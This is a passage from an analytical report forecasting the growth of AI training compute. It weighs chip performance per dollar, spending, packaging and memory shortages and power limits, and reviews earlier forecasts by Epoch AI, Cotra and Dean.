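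The share of the world's chips used for a single training run has more room to grow. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. A third of those chips, running for nine months at 40% utilisation, would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, which was the largest known training run according to Epoch AI. A developer like OpenAI could therefore train much larger models without buying more chips, if it were willing to take chips away from other work.

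OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

Of the rates in the table, only performance per dollar depends directly on chip progress. Epoch AI calculates it across 24 kinds of chip, weighted by spending on each, in constant 2025 dollars. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits shows no improvement, which avoids the main distortion in Huang's law.

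Performance per dollar improved in bursts. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who measured it in mid-2024 might have concluded that progress was ending. This uneven pace is also why the 90% confidence interval for the whole period is wide, at 1.36-fold to 1.66-fold a year.

A longer comparison gives almost the same average. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 and offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also an average gain of 1.49-fold a year over the nine years, although it includes the one-time gain from Tensor Cores.

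### Three cases for the next five years

Compute sold grew 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold, which implies that spending on chips grew 1.68-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49). The quarterly spending that Epoch AI lists supports this figure, adding up to about $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, a 1.63-fold increase.

In the three cases below, spending keeps growing 1.68-fold a year for five years and only performance per dollar differs.

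| Performance per dollar | Compute sold each year | Compute sold after five years | Compute in service after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.49-fold a year | Grows 2.5-fold | 98-fold | 98-fold |
| Slows to 1.2-fold a year | Grows 2.0-fold | 33-fold | 43-fold |
| Stops completely | Grows 1.68-fold | 13-fold | 23-fold |

Growth of 1.2-fold a year means doubling every 3.8 years, which is about how quickly Nvidia's chips would speed up if their only gains came from transistor density growing as it has since 2020. A complete stop is stricter than the ten-year test, which still allows growth of 7% a year. At 7%, compute sold would rise 19-fold in five years, compared with 13-fold under a complete stop. The previous section's 51% chance of an end by 2028 does not apply to any of these cases, because it concerns transistor density rather than performance per dollar.

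The last column matters more to developers because they train on all their chips, not just the newest. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips in service amount to only about 13 months of sales at the current pace. If growth then slows, purchases keep adding to this small stock, so the total grows faster than sales. Over the first five years, a complete stop therefore cuts compute in service by a factor of 4.3 and annual sales by a factor of 7.3.

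Forecasting the largest training run from these figures requires holding constant its share of the world's chips, its length, its utilisation and its number format, and assuming that no chip wears out within five years. The largest run then grows by the same factor as the compute in service. Even if progress continues, this growth falls far short of the past trend of fivefold a year, which would give more than 3,000-fold growth in five years. Developers can exceed the 98-fold figure for a while by giving a single run a larger share of their chips.

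The forecast for a complete stop in hardware progress depends on how much of past growth came from spending and how much from better chips. At the low end of the confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar, spending grew 1.84-fold a year, and sales would rise 21-fold in the five years after a stop. At the high end, spending grew 1.51-fold a year, and sales would rise eightfold.

Buyers might also respond to a stop by spending more to make up for the missing progress, or by spending less because compute no longer gets cheaper. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had reported no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of its July quarter.

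### When spending can grow only as fast as the economy

Epoch AI estimates that total investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output. If investment grew by 68% a year for another five years while the economy grew by 3% a year, it would reach about 11% of world output. Investors would spend that much only if AI were already earning enormous sums or speeding up economic growth.

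Hardware progress becomes far more important once spending levels off as a share of the economy. At current rates, better performance per dollar accounts for 44% of the logarithmic growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for the rest. If spending grows by only 3% a year, performance per dollar accounts for 93%.

Suppose compute sales grow 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, when spending reaches its maximum share of the economy. Spending then grows by 3% a year until 2040. Suppose also that each chip stays in service for five years.

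| Performance per dollar in the 2030s | Compute sold each year by 2040 | Compute in service by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.49-fold a year | 73-fold | 138-fold |
| Grows 1.2-fold a year | 8-fold | 24-fold |
| Stops completely | 1.3-fold | 6-fold |

If hardware progress stops completely, compute in service still rises about fivefold by 2035, because five years of purchases at the new level accumulate. Old chips then start to leave service as quickly as new ones arrive, and the total grows by only 3% a year, doubling every 23 years. A forecaster who looked only at the early 2030s could easily miss that progress had stopped.

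The timing of a stop therefore matters as much as its likelihood. If performance per dollar stops improving in 2026, rising investment can offset much of the loss for several years. If it stops improving in 2031, when investment has already reached its limit, training compute would nearly stop growing by the late 2030s, apart from gains in how developers use their chips.

Longer construction times could slow growth before investment reaches its limit. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed for the next expansion. A cluster expected in about 2030 by simple extrapolation would then arrive in about 2035. Developers could give training a larger share of their chips, but this would sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for only another year or two.

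### Packaging, memory and power

Besides transistors, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which have recently been harder to get. The memory sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. These companies could get more logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but they had to wait for new production lines to get more packaging or memory.

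Packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory then became scarcer. All three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are almost sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Advanced logic could become scarce next, as Nvidia moves to a 3 nm process with Rubin.

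Memory costs also limit how far cheaper transistors can improve performance per dollar. Memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024. Even if all the other components became free, the total would fall by only one-third, so the same component spending would buy at most 1.5 times as many chips. A forecast of performance per dollar therefore needs a forecast of memory prices as well as logic density.

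Electricity supply limits training compute, and more money can't quickly raise that limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, even though their energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year. Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If these trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues think the chips and the money are attainable but expect power to be the main constraint, which would push developers to spread training across several sites.

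Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of power, including cooling and other equipment. With continued progress, compute in service would rise 98-fold in five years and energy efficiency 4.3-fold, so the chips would need about 680 gigawatts. If performance per dollar and efficiency both stopped improving, compute would rise 23-fold, but the chips would need almost the same amount of power. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, so the assumed growth in spending would be very hard to sustain in either case.

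A shortage of electricity makes energy efficiency more important than price. If the industry could increase its power supply only tenfold in five years, to 300 gigawatts, compute could rise 43-fold if efficiency kept improving at its current rate, but only tenfold if it didn't improve. Forecasters who expect power to be the constraint should use the trend in operations per joule instead of performance per dollar. Operations per joule doubles every 2.4 years in the data that Pilz and colleagues collected.

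Companies have so far expanded individual sites faster than the older trends implied. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Pilz and colleagues' extrapolation gives 500,000 H100 equivalents for June 2026 and 1 million for June 2027. They count equivalents at 16-bit precision, so the two measures may not match exactly.

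### How Epoch AI's 2024 forecast has held up

The 2024 study asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
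| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the calculation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last row reflects that training steps must run one after another, and adding chips speeds up each step only to a point. The study projected that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip production, which would be limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

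GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Training compute therefore grew about fourfold a year, faster than the roughly threefold a year needed from then on to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. No larger run has been confirmed, so it is uncertain whether growth continued at that pace in 2026.

The study's power forecast was too low, at about 30 gigawatts for AI data centres in the United States by 2030. All the chips sold worldwide by 2025 would need 30 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US, so the US share would be about 22 gigawatts. Some of those chips were not yet installed, but the US is likely to pass the 2030 figure years early.

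The study was right about which components would limit chip production. Packaging and memory held back supply in 2024 and 2025, before power stopped the growth of the largest sites. This shows that a different constraint can limit growth before 2030, but it does not refute the study's ranking, which concerned the largest run possible in that year.

The study's chip estimate can also be used to test a complete stop in hardware progress. The study calculated that the equivalent of 100 million H100s could perform a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 22 million. The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If performance per dollar then stopped improving but spending kept growing 1.68-fold a year, the total would reach about 460 million by the end of 2030, and the run would need only 5% of them.

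Power would be a bigger problem. The study's figure of 6 gigawatts for this run is based on chips four times as efficient as those that trained Llama 3.1, a further doubling of efficiency from 8-bit formats, and a run three times as long. If chip efficiency stopped at the B200's level, about 1.6 times the H100's, the run would need about 14 gigawatts. Developers would have to spread it over several sites, but the study gives 45 gigawatts as the upper end of what is possible. A stop in hardware progress would make the run forecast for 2030 more expensive but would not rule it out.

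Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also expects the main trends to continue until 2030. It says the most credible reasons for a departure from these trends are changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

### What would soften a stop

If new chips stopped improving, old ones would keep their value. A buyer today can get about seven times as much performance per dollar as five years ago, so replacing an old chip can be worthwhile even if it still works. Without that progress, owners would run their chips until repairs or failures became too expensive. If service life rose from five years to eight, buying chips at a constant rate would eventually give owners 1.6 times as many working chips. An H100 bought for $26,000 would cost $3,250 a year instead of $5,200, before electricity and repairs.

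Buyers might also pay less for the same design. On Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of the difference arises because Nvidia's figure is based on what customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, while Google's is close to what it costs to have the chips made. If competition forced Nvidia's prices down until the gap disappeared, buyers would get a one-time gain equivalent to 2.3 years of progress at the current rate.

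That competition is growing. Google's partner Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings. If chips make up half the cost of a data centre, multiplying their performance per dollar by 2.5 multiplies the whole data centre's performance per dollar by only 1.4.

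Experience would probably lower production costs as well. In the complete-stop case, cumulative production grows 23-fold, or 4.5 doublings. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling, as in the earlier example of Wright's law, a chip of the same design would become 2.7 times cheaper. Performance per dollar would then rise about 1.2-fold a year even if no chip became faster, which contradicts the assumption of a complete stop. A shortage could cancel this gain, as GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 even though production was growing.

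Slower progress would also give specialised designs more time to recoup their costs, as Thompson and Spanuth argued. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* describes specialisation as a route to further gains "at least temporarily". Measures of peak speed can miss such gains. A November 2026 analysis listed on the AI chips page found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips. Training places different demands on hardware, so it may not see the same improvement.

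Finally, developers would have less reason to wait for better chips. In the model of the longest training run, hardware progress contributes a factor of 1.49 to total growth of 3.8-fold a year. Without it, the best length for a training run rises from 9 months to about 13. The longer run uses 1.4 times as much compute, which makes up for about 11 months of lost hardware progress.

### Hardware assumptions in forecasts of advanced AI

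Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability depend on how much compute developers can afford. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She assumed that performance per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 1.32-fold a year. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

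Her hardware assumption was reasonable but has recently been too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI still put the historical improvement in AI chips at about 30% a year, almost exactly her figure, but the rate since 2023 is 49%. Over five years, her rate gives a 4-fold improvement and the recent rate gives 7.3-fold. Her spending assumption is further from the current trend. She assumed that spending would double every two years, which is 1.41-fold growth a year, while the cost of frontier training has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Together, her two assumptions give 23-fold growth in training compute in the five years after 2025, compared with 98-fold in the case of continued progress.

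Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the scenario AI 2027, covers a much shorter period. Dean expected chips to improve 1.35-fold a year and production to grow 1.65-fold, so that the world's AI compute would rise from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. His forecast implies 18 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from Epoch AI's estimate, it will reach about 125 million by the end of 2027.

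A complete stop in hardware progress would affect the two forecasts very differently. It would reduce the growth Dean forecasts over two years by a factor of 1.8, and one extra year of rising production would nearly make up the difference. Cotra's forecast extends for decades, and her assumed rate of hardware progress would improve performance per dollar about 1,000-fold between 2025 and 2050. Most of the compute she expected to be affordable by mid-century depends on chips continuing to improve.
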